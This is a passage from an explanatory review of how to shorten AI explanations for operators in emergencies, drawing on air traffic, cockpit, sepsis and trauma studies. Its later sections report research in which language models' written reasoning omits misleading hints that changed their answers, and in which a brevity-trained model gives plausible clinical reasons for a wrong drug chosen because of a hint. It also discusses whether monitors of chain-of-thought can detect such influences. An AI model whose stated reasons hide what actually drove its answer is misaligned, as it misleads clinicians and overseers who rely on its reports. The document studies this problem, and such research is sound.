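- the justification, 5 minutes
- the basis of the justification, 30 minutes
- a full summary of the data, 60 minutes
- all the data, including anomalies and the alternatives considered, more than 60 minutes

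For Alicante, the designers used the controllers' tasks to decide which levels were needed, and set much shorter times. They then removed more levels that controllers found unnecessary in an early trial. A controller at Alicante is supposed to take in the traffic, the proposed change and its main reason in ten seconds, which is the time the original scheme gives a commander at the top level for the main claim alone.

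Both designs draw on construal level theory from social psychology, which holds that people think abstractly about events that seem far away, in time or space for example, and in concrete detail about those that seem near. This supports offering several levels of detail, but it does not obviously support giving the busiest controller the shortest explanation. An aircraft about to land is very near, so the theory would predict an interest in detail. The better argument for a short message is that a controller at peak traffic has no time to read a long one.

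The reading times are design targets, not measurements. Venditti and colleagues had tested only early versions with controllers and planned a final validation with a realistic prototype. Stroeve and colleagues report that tower controllers used the final prototype in eight sessions in a full tower simulator. The controllers found the explanations clear and appreciated that, but the explanations did not always arrive in time. The assistant also fell short of its goal for technical maturity. The controllers' feedback does not show how many seconds they need to read each level, so the ten-second target for level 2 still needs to be tested with a stopwatch or an eye tracker.

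Such a test would have to include controllers who are looking elsewhere. When the assistant changes the order, the affected numbers blink for ten seconds, and then the new order remains on the strips. Stroeve and colleagues work through a scenario in which the assistant moves a departure ahead of an arrival while something near the runway distracts the controller. The controller misses the blinking, is briefly confused by the new order, and then clears the departure too late, so the arriving aircraft has to abandon its landing. Shortening the explanation would not help in this scenario, because the controller missed the signal that there was something to explain.

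Progressive disclosure also assumes that operators know when they need more detail. A controller who accepts a plausible reason at level 2 will not click through to level 3, where the data might show that the reason is wrong. In an emergency that allows only 30 seconds in total, an explanation that takes up to a minute to read is useless. Venditti and colleagues suggest that AI could one day choose the level by estimating the controller's mental load, an idea that a later section discusses.

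### Short alerts and open conversation in the cockpit

A chat assistant is an extreme form of progressive disclosure. The operator can ask for any detail but gets none without asking. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared such an assistant with one that gives short alerts unprompted, testing 23 pilots in a flight simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most held private rather than airline licences, so the results mostly concern trained pilots who don't fly professionally.

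One group had LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), which reads the aircraft's speed, position and engine data from the simulator, compares the situation with reports of past accidents, and issues brief warnings as text and speech. In one flight, it warned the pilot about the choice of runway, gave reminders about the flaps and landing gear, and then warned about problems with airspeed. The other group had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, with access to aircraft manuals and other flying advice. Pilots could type or speak their questions to it. The pilots did not know which system the researchers had developed to prevent these accidents.

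Both scenarios recreated the conditions of real accidents. The pilots flew a small, fully loaded aircraft from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day when the thin air made climbing difficult. In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only visible sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and pilots could pass only by abandoning the take-off. Eighty per cent of the pilots with LISA abandoned it, while every pilot with the chat assistant took off, lost control and crashed.

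In the second scenario the engine worked, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb to 14,500 feet to clear the mountains. They had two attempts. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with four of the eleven (36 per cent) with the chat assistant.

The chat assistant contributed to two of the crashes. Nine of the eleven pilots who had it did not use it in the second scenario, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and lost trust after the first. The two who did got wrong advice about the flaps. The advice was based on most training aircraft, which take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but this aircraft's 419-page handbook says they should be up in these conditions. Following the advice made it harder for the aircraft to climb, and both pilots lost control and crashed. The advice also reinforced a mistake most pilots were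 already inclined to make, so a pilot with doubts had less reason to check the handbook.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that a good cockpit interface is succinct, accurate and timely, and many of the pilots complained that the chat assistant was verbose. But the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was due to length, because the assistants differed in other ways. LISA gave warnings without being asked, whereas a pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask the chat assistant about it. LISA also had live data from the aircraft and based its warnings on accidents of the same kind, while the chat assistant answered from documents. Most of the second group also stopped using their assistant, so the 36 per cent largely reflects how pilots performed without help.

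To isolate the effect of brevity, a test would have needed LISA to issue the same warnings at the same moments in a short and a long version. It would also have needed warnings with and without reasons, since many of LISA's alerts were reminders or instructions rather than explanations. As the flap advice shows, such a test would have to treat accuracy separately from length, because a wrong flap setting could cause a crash however quickly it can be read.

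The study used Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that newer ones have long superseded, so it is poor evidence about how often a current model would give wrong flap advice. But even with a better model, if the assistant waits for questions, the pilot still has to notice the problem, put it into words and listen to the answer while flying the aircraft.

### Speech, icons and highlighting

Operators can also listen to an explanation, which leaves their eyes free for the instruments or the view outside. This is one reason TCAS announces its commands aloud. But listening is slower than reading. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the 28-word message from the first section takes 11 seconds to hear, compared with seven to read. Listeners also can't skim or glance back at a number, and speech competes with the radio and the rest of the crew. Speech therefore suits a short command or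 warning better than the reasons behind it. The MIT study does not show whether this is true, because both assistants could use speech as well as text.

Operators recognise icons quickly once they have learned them. The Alicante assistant uses an upward arrow and a magenta box to mark an aircraft that has moved up the order. Symbols like these, or the red square in TCAS, show well what has changed or where the danger is, but an arrow cannot show that the aircraft moved up because it was approaching too fast. McDermott and Folds recommend pictograms that expand into more detail, and narrated stories that combine several media, which they expect to be easier on the user. They present these as design ideas and say that progressive disclosure still needs research in human-machine teams. The simulator sessions for the Alicante assistant tested the whole display, so they do not show what the arrow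 contributed.

More evidence supports highlighting. Spillner and colleagues found that, compared with no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. All three formats showed which data had mattered most. Highlighting was probably quickest because it marked a table that participants had already studied, whereas they had to work out the chart and read the text from the beginning. Before their main experiments, Lage and colleagues also found that colouring the conditions and conclusions made rules easier to follow, and that a list of rules seemed easier than the same content in paragraphs.

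The slower formats were more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, text multiplied the odds that they would switch to its suggestion by about 6.5, and a bar chart by about 4.9, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlighting had no clear effect. Text hardly helped participants with no experience of AI to tell good advice from bad, though it took them the most time. With text, they switched in 76.7 per cent of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. Participants with AI experience did better with text, switching in 51.1 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong.

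Format may not account for all of these differences. The groups with highlighting or no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions and then worked out explanations to match. The chart and text groups saw a real model's suggestions, with explanations calculated from the model. The participants were also online volunteers with no deadline. But an operator's display already shows the readings behind many recommendations, such as an aircraft's speed or a patient's blood pressure, so highlighting the one that mattered most adds no words to read and directs the operator's eyes to the value they would need to check.

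## Whether a shortened explanation is still faithful

Highlighting one reading as the most important helps an operator only if that reading influenced the recommendation most. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the system's output. A short explanation can be unfaithful in two ways. The method used to work out the reasons can misstate what the model did (a *method error*), and cutting those reasons down to a few words can misstate the full explanation (a *shortening error*). A longer message can correct a shortening error, but correcting a method error requires a better method or a different model.

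Shapley values, the feature attributions described earlier, can misrepresent which inputs matter even when software computes them exactly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) treats an input as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that is enough to determine the output. For many functions, such an input gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. An operator with time to check only one reading could therefore check an irrelevant one.

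Faithfulness is different from *plausibility*, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Suppose a hospital system warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gives high lactate as the reason. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, so any doctor would find this plausible. But the model may have learned that doctors order lactate tests for patients they are already worried about, and reacted to the test being ordered rather than to its result. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes image explanation methods that produce coherent-looking results even when the underlying model is random. Expert knowledge is therefore not enough to judge faithfulness without testing the explanation against the model.

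### How researchers test faithfulness

One common test deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. A companion test keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays about the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the usual names for these measures, *comprehensiveness* for the first and *sufficiency* for the second.

Both tests share a weakness with Shapley values, because something has to replace a deleted input. Replacing a blood pressure reading with zero describes a patient whose heart has stopped, while replacing it with the average describes a healthy one. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image-recognition network, using over 2,000 pictures. They replaced the most important pixels with zeros, averages, random noise and other fillers,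 and the ranking of the methods changed with the filler. They also proved that even for a linear model, the best-scoring methods differ between zeros and noise. Altered pictures can also be unlike any in the network's training data, so its output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the deleted part mattered. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites a deliberately wrong attribution that beat leading methods on tests of this kind.

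Another test asks whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a predictor a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question. The predictor guesses the model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

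gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 30 per cent.

This test comes close to what an operator wants to know, such as whether the recommendation would still stand if the wind changed. But the result depends on which similar cases the researchers choose, and a good average can hide dangerous exceptions. An explanation can also score almost as well without inside knowledge of the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations of OpenAI's GPT-5 models with ones from other companies' models that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent.

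Researchers can also change an input and check whether the explanation reflects the change. With language models, they often add a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that each test covers only one task or shortcut, so a model whose explanations mention the professor's opinion may still leave out other influences. The test also requires that the hint change the model's answer, which Mayne and colleagues note is becoming less common. The measured rate also depends on what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

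Different tests can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that the choice of test must be justified by what the explanation is for. A supplier's claim that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier names the test.

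### What two reasons out of five leave out

An invented sepsis score shows how a shortening error arises. The score starts from a base of 0.10, and the system issues a warning at 0.30 or above. Five readings move the score for one patient:

| Reading | Contribution |
|---|---|
| High lactate | +0.25 |
| Fast breathing | +0.15 |
| Raised temperature | +0.06 |
| Normal blood pressure | −0.14 |
| Normal white cell count | −0.10 |

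The contributions add up to +0.22, so the score is 0.32 and the system issues a warning. Suppose there is no method error, so these numbers describe the model exactly. The display shows only the two largest contributions so that a clinician can read them in a second: "High lactate, fast breathing."

Ignoring plus and minus signs, the five contributions total 0.70, and the two on the display account for 0.40 of it, or 57 per cent. That sounds like most of the explanation. But the base plus these two contributions comes to 0.50, so a warning that barely passed the threshold looks like a clear one. The gap between the implied score and the real one depends only on what the display leaves out:

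implied score − real score = −(sum of the omitted contributions)

Here the omitted contributions sum to −0.18, so the score implied by the shortened explanation is 0.18 too high. If they had cancelled out, the implied score would have matched the model's actual score. The percentage of the total shown is therefore a poor guide to how misleading a shortened explanation is.

Printing the real score of 0.32 next to the two reasons would correct the number, but the clinician still wouldn't know what was lowering it. If the blood pressure cuff had slipped and given a worthless reading, the score without that reading would be 0.46. A clinician who had seen normal blood pressure among the reasons could work out that the system was underestimating the risk. The display also omits the raised temperature, which made the smallest contribution, but without it the score would have been 0.26 and there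 would have been no warning.

The standard tests give conflicting results for this short version. Shanklin and colleagues give a formula for sufficiency that subtracts the score based on the selected inputs from the real score, and a lower result counts as more faithful. The two reasons get 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 and all five get 0, so the misleading version counts as more faithful. Another measure, *infidelity*, compares the change that an explanation predicts with the actual change. Removing all five readings lowers the score by 0.22. The full explanation predicts exactly that and the short one predicts 0.40, so the full explanation is more faithful by this measure.

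### Ways of shortening compared

The same warning can take several short forms. The implied score is the base plus the stated contributions.

| Form | Example | Implied score | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two factors | High lactate, fast breathing | 0.50 | Evidence against |
| Top two and the remainder | High lactate, fast breathing; other readings lower the score by 0.18 | 0.32 | Which other readings |
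| One reason for, one against | High lactate, but normal blood pressure | 0.21 | Further reasons on both sides |
| Contrast with the next-best option | Sepsis rather than dehydration: raised temperature | None | What the two options share |
| Short rule with limits | Lactate, breathing rate and temperature all high; adults only | None | How close the case is to the threshold |
| Confidence figure | 32 in 100 such patients have sepsis | 0.32 | All the reasons |

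Lists of top factors are already common outside emergencies. American lenders must by law state the principal reasons for refusing someone credit, and Shanklin and colleagues analyse one bank's proposal for choosing a fixed number of reasons by their average contribution. A refused applicant mainly wants to know what counted against them, but an operator deciding whether to accept a recommendation needs to know the reasons both for and against it. A design that suits a credit notice may therefore not suit an emergency display. Adding the remainder, as in the second row, makes the figures add up and takes only a few extra words.

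The rule for selecting what to show needs to be fixed in advance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied explanations that describe what would have to change for the output to be different. There are usually many of these, so a supplier can pick ones that hide awkward behaviour. Outsiders may not be able to tell this from ordinary variation, even when the supplier is very open about its methods.

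Showing one reason for and one against keeps the conflict visible. In the example, this pair implies a score of 0.21, which is below the warning threshold, so it errs in the opposite direction from the top two factors. Also showing the totals, 0.46 for and 0.24 against, would fix this. *Evaluative AI* takes the idea further by presenting evidence for and against several options without recommending any. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". In its example, a system lists several possible diagnoses for a skin lesion, with the evidence for and against each. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes formal models of argument as a basis for such systems. The operator would have to compare the options, which takes time that a pilot with half a minute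 does not have, so this approach is better suited to a diversion with plenty of fuel.

A contrastive explanation is shorter because it leaves out what two options have in common. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested such explanations with 628 online participants whose task was to recommend exercises. Their software predicted what a person would probably choose and explained only where the AI's choice differed. Participants' own skill at the task improved more than with ordinary explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. However, the participants were volunteers, and learning is a different goal from deciding well in an emergency. The danger for operators is that the omitted information may matter. "Linz rather than Graz: longer runway" is no help if a storm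 is approaching both airports. The explanation also has to compare the AI's choice with the option the operator has in mind.

A short rule is completely faithful if it holds whenever its conditions are met. In the sepsis example, "high lactate and fast breathing" is not such a rule, because the two readings bring the score to only 0.26 when blood pressure and white cell count are normal. Adding raised temperature makes the rule true, if no other reading can lower the score further. A complicated model may have no short rules that are always true. Whether a set of inputs is enough also depends on what values the other inputs can take, as *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) discusses, so the message should state the limits on those values.

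A confidence figure takes the least time to read. If it is well calibrated, about 32 of every 100 patients with this score do have sepsis. But like the Alicante assistant's phrase giving the expected runway time, it describes the output rather than its cause, so a clinician can't tell from it that a cuff has slipped. It is therefore more useful alongside a reason than in place of one.

### What language models leave out

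When a language model reasons before it answers, an operator in a hurry would see only the answer or a short explanation. So it matters whether the long reasoning is faithful and whether the short text preserves what was in it.

The long reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. Young followed the design of a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In that experiment, unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

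More information is lost between the reasoning and the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which these models had chosen the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4 per cent, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. The share of reasoning-only mentions ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 visible answers.

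These figures come from searching for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", and a long text has more chances to contain one. The visible texts were also answers to exam questions rather than summaries written to explain the choice. A model told to name whatever influenced it might do better. Still, a designer can't assume the short text will include the most important part of the long one.

Some of the long text isn't worth keeping either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked nine models' internal signals and found that the answer was often fixed well before the written reasoning reached it. The text after that point looked like reasoning but wasn't needed to produce the answer. Deleting it would lose little, but a reader can't tell from the text alone where it starts.

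Explanations look more faithful in tests based on prediction. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. The models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent in predicting their decisions. Short explanations written for users led to the same conclusion as the long reasoning. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should swerve. It let four men die, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians.

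Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared step-by-step reasoning with explanations written after the answer. When AI models made the predictions, explanations written after the answer were slightly more useful on average. They raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points, compared with 30.2 for step-by-step reasoning. Explanations also helped human participants. The questions were short and general ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?") and the models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the result suggests that a short, targeted explanation can be as informative as a long one.

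### Training models to reason briefly

Developers can also shorten the reasoning itself by training a model to use fewer tokens. The answer then appears sooner, but the decisions may change as well as the text. Few studies have directly tested how this affects faithfulness. The most thorough is *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which applied three training methods to three small open models, across 15 settings. The methods either cut off responses at a fixed limit, set a target length for each question, or rewarded responses for being shorter than others to the same question.

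Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the prediction test and found that faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. For the model Olmo3-7B, training with target lengths shortened the reasoning by about 70 per cent and reduced the gain from 38.4 to about 21 per cent. But another method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 per cent and raised the gain from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent. Most of the losses came from less consistent answers rather than from shorter reasoning. The trained models varied more in how they answered the same question, and no explanation can make that variation predictable.

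In a diabetes task, for example, Olmo3-7B based its answers almost entirely on the patient's glucose level before training, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium target length, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. The gain fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. A clinician reading only the explanation would have seen little difference.

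Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether another AI model could detect from the reasoning that a hint had changed the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that whether such an influence can be detected is a separate question from whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal computation. In one of their studies, a monitor could distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

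After training for brevity, a model's reasoning still mostly showed when it had adjusted its answer to suit the user's views, even when the reasoning was 70 per cent shorter. The exception was heavy shortening on medical questions, where the hints were sentences such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". At the smallest target length, one model's detection score on these questions fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

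One question described a patient who became rigid and feverish after surgery. The correct treatment was dantrolene, but the hint stated that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both the original Qwen3-8B and its heavily shortened version followed the hint. The original gave the hint as its reason, while the shortened version gave clinical reasons for the wrong drug. In an emergency department, the second explanation would be more dangerous because it gives the doctor no sign that the answer came from the hint.

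Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier tests of length penalties. One found no consistent effect on detection, and the other found a decline in toy tasks. None of this work tested summaries written for operators. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured other effects of shortening, including how often models flag questions that can't be answered from the information provided. One small model flagged 51.0 per cent of them before training for brevity and about 35 per cent afterwards, though a larger model improved slightly. An operator's assistant needs this ability whenever a sensor fails or a test result has not arrived.

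For now, it is safer to leave the model's reasoning unchanged and shorten only what the operator sees. This avoids changing the decisions and keeps the long reasoning available for checking the summary. However, operators wait longer than they would if the model reasoned briefly.

### Models that people can read directly

A model that people can read needs no separate explanation method, so there is no error from such a method. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compared two readable models with a neural network for choosing a diversion airport. The work is part of an advisory system for pilots that the German Aerospace Center is developing.

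The data came from an online survey of 46 participants, in which Airbus A320 pilots ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. The airports differed in seven factors, such as distance, crosswind, remaining fuel and spare runway length. The researchers combined the airports into 7,140 new scenarios and used a formula to estimate pilots' preferred airport in each from the most similar original scenarios.

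Both readable models consist of if-then rules that evolve during training. In one, each rule sets a minimum and maximum for every input, which defines a box-shaped region. In the other, each rule covers a tilted oval region, so it can capture combinations of inputs, such as a crosswind that matters more on a short runway.

| Model | Agreement with the estimated preference | Readability |
|---|---|---|
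| Oval rules | 86.34% | Hard to read |
| Neural network | 82.20% | Not directly readable |
| Box rules | 78.33% | Easiest to read |

The most accurate model was a rule-based one, contrary to the common belief that neural networks are always more accurate. But its rules are readable only in principle. There are 21 inputs, seven factors for each of three airports, so a box rule has 42 limits. An oval rule needs 21 numbers for its centre and 231 for its shape and tilt. Quintero Guzman and colleagues consider the oval rules the best compromise but acknowledge that they are difficult to interpret. The rules that pilots could read agreed with the estimated preference about four percentage points less often than the neural network did.

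The 7,140 scenarios also make the accuracy figures look more reliable than they are. Twelve scenarios with three airports each make 36 airports, and there are 7,140 ways to choose three from 36. Each airport therefore appears in 595 scenarios, and a random split puts the same airports in both the training and the test data. The test mostly measures how well each model reproduces the formula that supplied the correct answers, rather than how well it would predict pilots' choices in a new emergency, and no pilots have used the models yet.

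Shortening can also introduce errors when a model is designed to be readable. Reading 42 limits at four a second takes more than ten seconds, and several rules may apply at once. A display would have to leave out the limits that are not close to being broken, which can mislead in the same way as showing the top two factors in the sepsis example. But with a readable model, anyone can check the short version against the rule itself. For problems with few inputs, this is a good reason to try a readable model first and accept a more complex one only if it is clearly more accurate on realistic cases.

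### A useful reason or a complete one

One could reply that nobody expects complete explanations from people or machines. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research, describes a short story about an accident with more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. People explaining the accident mention only a few. Listeners can usually fill in the rest, according to *Explainable AI* (2017), and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that an incomplete cause can still be useful for a particular purpose. A controller who reads "BAW412 approaching too fast" does not need to be told that the runway must be clear for a landing.

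A shortened explanation is still faithful when the operator already knows what is missing and can check and act on the reason given, and when the omitted reasons are too weak to change the recommendation. A designer can test the last condition by comparing each reason's contribution with the margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold. If the threshold for a sepsis score is 0.30 and the score is 0.75, the margin is 0.45, so removing the +0.06 for temperature would not change the recommendation. If the score is 0.32, the margin is only 0.02, and removing any one of the three readings that raised the score could have changed it. Adding the word "borderline", which takes a quarter of a second to read, conveys this in a way that two reasons alone cannot.

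The reply is weaker when someone selects reasons because people find them convincing. *Selective Explanations* (2023) highlighted only some of the words behind an AI's judgement of a text, using people's input to choose them. This reduced over-reliance in one of its two studies, possibly because the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent in cases where the AI was wrong. Selection by human judgement can therefore help people decide, but it can also filter out strange influences, such as the existence of a lactate test, that would reveal a faulty model.

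If a template displays a true fact that did not influence the recommendation, its heading should not present that fact as a reason. For example, "Storm approaching Graz" may help a pilot even if the weather played no part in the recommendation. But under the heading "Reason", it would make the pilot think that the storm had been taken into account. "Also note" would be an accurate heading.

The software needs to store both the full explanation and the exact message it displayed, so that an investigator reviewing the event can tell whether a clinician who overlooked the normal blood pressure missed it on the screen or was never shown it.

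## When the explanation arrives

An operator can use an explanation only while the decision is still open, although an investigator can read a stored one months later. Designers have four options for timing. The system can show context before it recommends anything, as the TCAS traffic advisory does, or show the explanation with the recommendation. It can also wait to give advice until the operator has reached an initial answer, or save the detailed explanation for review after the event.

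| Timing | Cost in time during the emergency | Error it tends to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Context before any recommendation | Little, because most of the reading happens earlier | Preparing for the wrong event, or treating a highlighted fact as advice |
| Explanation with the recommendation | All the reading and checking | Over-reliance |
| Advice after the operator's first answer | The first answer, plus a second look if the two disagree | Under-reliance, or advice that comes too late |
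| Detail after the event | None | Following doubtful advice because it is on record |

Designers usually show the explanation with the recommendation. The operator then starts from the system's answer and works backwards to check it, so the answer can act as an anchor. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes giving people more time when the AI is less confident, so that they can move away from a wrong prediction. In an emergency, however, the designer does not control how much time the operator has.

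Holding back the advice until the operator has answered avoids that anchor, but the operator's own first answer can become one. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing AI findings in medical imaging from the start with hiding them until people had given a provisional diagnosis. Summarising this and similar studies, Mastrianni and colleagues report that people who answer first can become less willing to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, and find such systems less useful. In a pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people followed AI advice more closely when it repeated their own mistaken judgement, though time pressure appeared to weaken this effect.

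An invented example shows how much time a first answer can take. In the 30-second budget from the first section, noticing and acting take 11 seconds, which leaves 19. Suppose the operator needs 12 seconds for a first answer, then 2 to see that the system agrees or 15 to think again if it doesn't. If they disagree in one case out of five, the average is 16.6 seconds, which fits. But a disagreement takes 27 seconds, so the operator runs out of time in exactly the cases where the advice could change the decision. The arrangement does let the system prepare its explanation while the operator is thinking, so a latency of ten seconds would add no delay.

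### Time before and after the first answer

Time pressure can come before or after a person's first answer. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports one of the anchoring experiments described in the first section, which varied the two periods separately. *Observation time* was the time people had for the task before giving a first answer without AI. *Final decision time* was the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion before giving a joint answer. The volunteers did spatial reasoning tasks and estimated how many objects they saw.

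More time for the final decision made participants more willing to accept the AI's suggestion, while the effect of more observation time depended on the task. Participants generally kept their first answers.

Designers who withhold advice until the operator has answered therefore need to leave time for the operator to consider it. If the first answer uses up nearly all the time, the operator will probably keep it whatever the system recommends. But following advice more often improves decisions only if the advice is better than the operator's own answer, so allowing more time after the advice appears doesn't guarantee accuracy. The puzzle experiments in the next section directly compare advice given before and after a first answer.

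### The trauma experiment

Mastrianni and colleagues tested timing with professionals, although it was not their main question. Thirty-five clinicians from six American hospital systems took part online: 20 from surgery, 10 from emergency medicine and 5 from critical care. All had trained in trauma life support, and 22 were still training in a specialty as residents or fellows.

Each clinician worked through 12 short patient cases based on real resuscitations at a children's hospital. The researchers chose cases that a statistical model rated as borderline for needing a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, much as a team leader at the foot of the bed would hear them. The recordings lasted 73 to 108 seconds, and clinicians then had 30 more seconds on a countdown clock to finish their answers.

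The clinicians had no AI support in three of the vignettes. In three others, a display summarised the information as the recorded voice reported it, marked abnormal findings and showed how vital signs were changing. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two treatments when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. The clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

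The researchers left out the answers of one clinician who had trouble playing the videos. The other 34 each made two decisions in each of 12 vignettes, for a total of 816 decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary plus recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary plus recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

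The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Without AI, clinicians were right about 55 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.22. Multiplying by 1.80 gives odds of 2.20, or about 69 per cent. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect, so only the comparison in the top row is statistically clear. The experiment shows that the summary and recommendation together were better than no AI, but not that the summary helped by itself or that adding the recommendation improved on the summary.

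For decisions the statistical model rated as borderline, the odds ratio for the full display compared with no AI was 2.23 (interval 1.29 to 3.87). Neither display changed how long clinicians took to reach a first or final answer.

### Recommendations that came after the decision

Clinicians often chose an answer and moved on to the next vignette before the recommendation appeared. This happened in 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation and 31 of the 102 with a wrong one. Clinicians gave about half of all first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs but before hearing the examination findings.

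Clinicians who were still there mostly kept their answers. They corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had given before a correct recommendation appeared, and abandoned two of the 31 right answers they had given before a wrong one appeared. So at this timing, they failed to take good advice more often than they gave in to bad advice. Whether the recommendation was right had no clear effect on the accuracy of their decisions.

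The counts also make it unclear why the full display did better. It was identical to the summary display until the recording ended. Yet among final answers chosen before then, 64 per cent were right with the full display, compared with 55 per cent with the summary alone and 56 per cent with no AI. Part of this gap arises because the early group excludes clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer, but including their original answers lowers the 64 per cent only to about 62. Most of the early advantage must therefore come from something other than reading the recommendation, such as chance or differences between the cases. The recommendations probably helped, since clinicians used them to correct 15 answers, but they may have contributed less than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

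The clinicians' reports fit a modest effect. Eighteen had considered the recommendations, and twelve had ignored them. An emergency physician wrote that a conflicting recommendation "forces me to stop and think", and that this was useful even if the AI was wrong. A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting" because it led to second-guessing. Because the recommendation arrived at the end, clinicians usually used it to check a decision they had already made, although Mastrianni and colleagues had not set out to make them answer first.

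The summary worked as an explanation in advance because it listed the kinds of patient information that the underlying risk models used. One physician who saw an early design described it as a way to "peek under the hood of the model". Clinicians used it to keep track of spoken findings and to check their own logic. They were less suspicious of it than of the recommendations, and one resident thought it should be "pretty objective". That trust could be misplaced, because a summary can emphasise the wrong finding or leave out a test that nobody has done yet. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing missing information as well as what is known.

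The setting limits how far these results apply. The clinicians worked alone at a computer, while a real trauma team makes decisions together around a patient. The clinicians could also move on to the next case as soon as they had an answer. A real team leader stays with the patient and might still see a recommendation that arrives a minute later, though by then someone may already have sent for blood.

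### Why the advice could not be ready sooner

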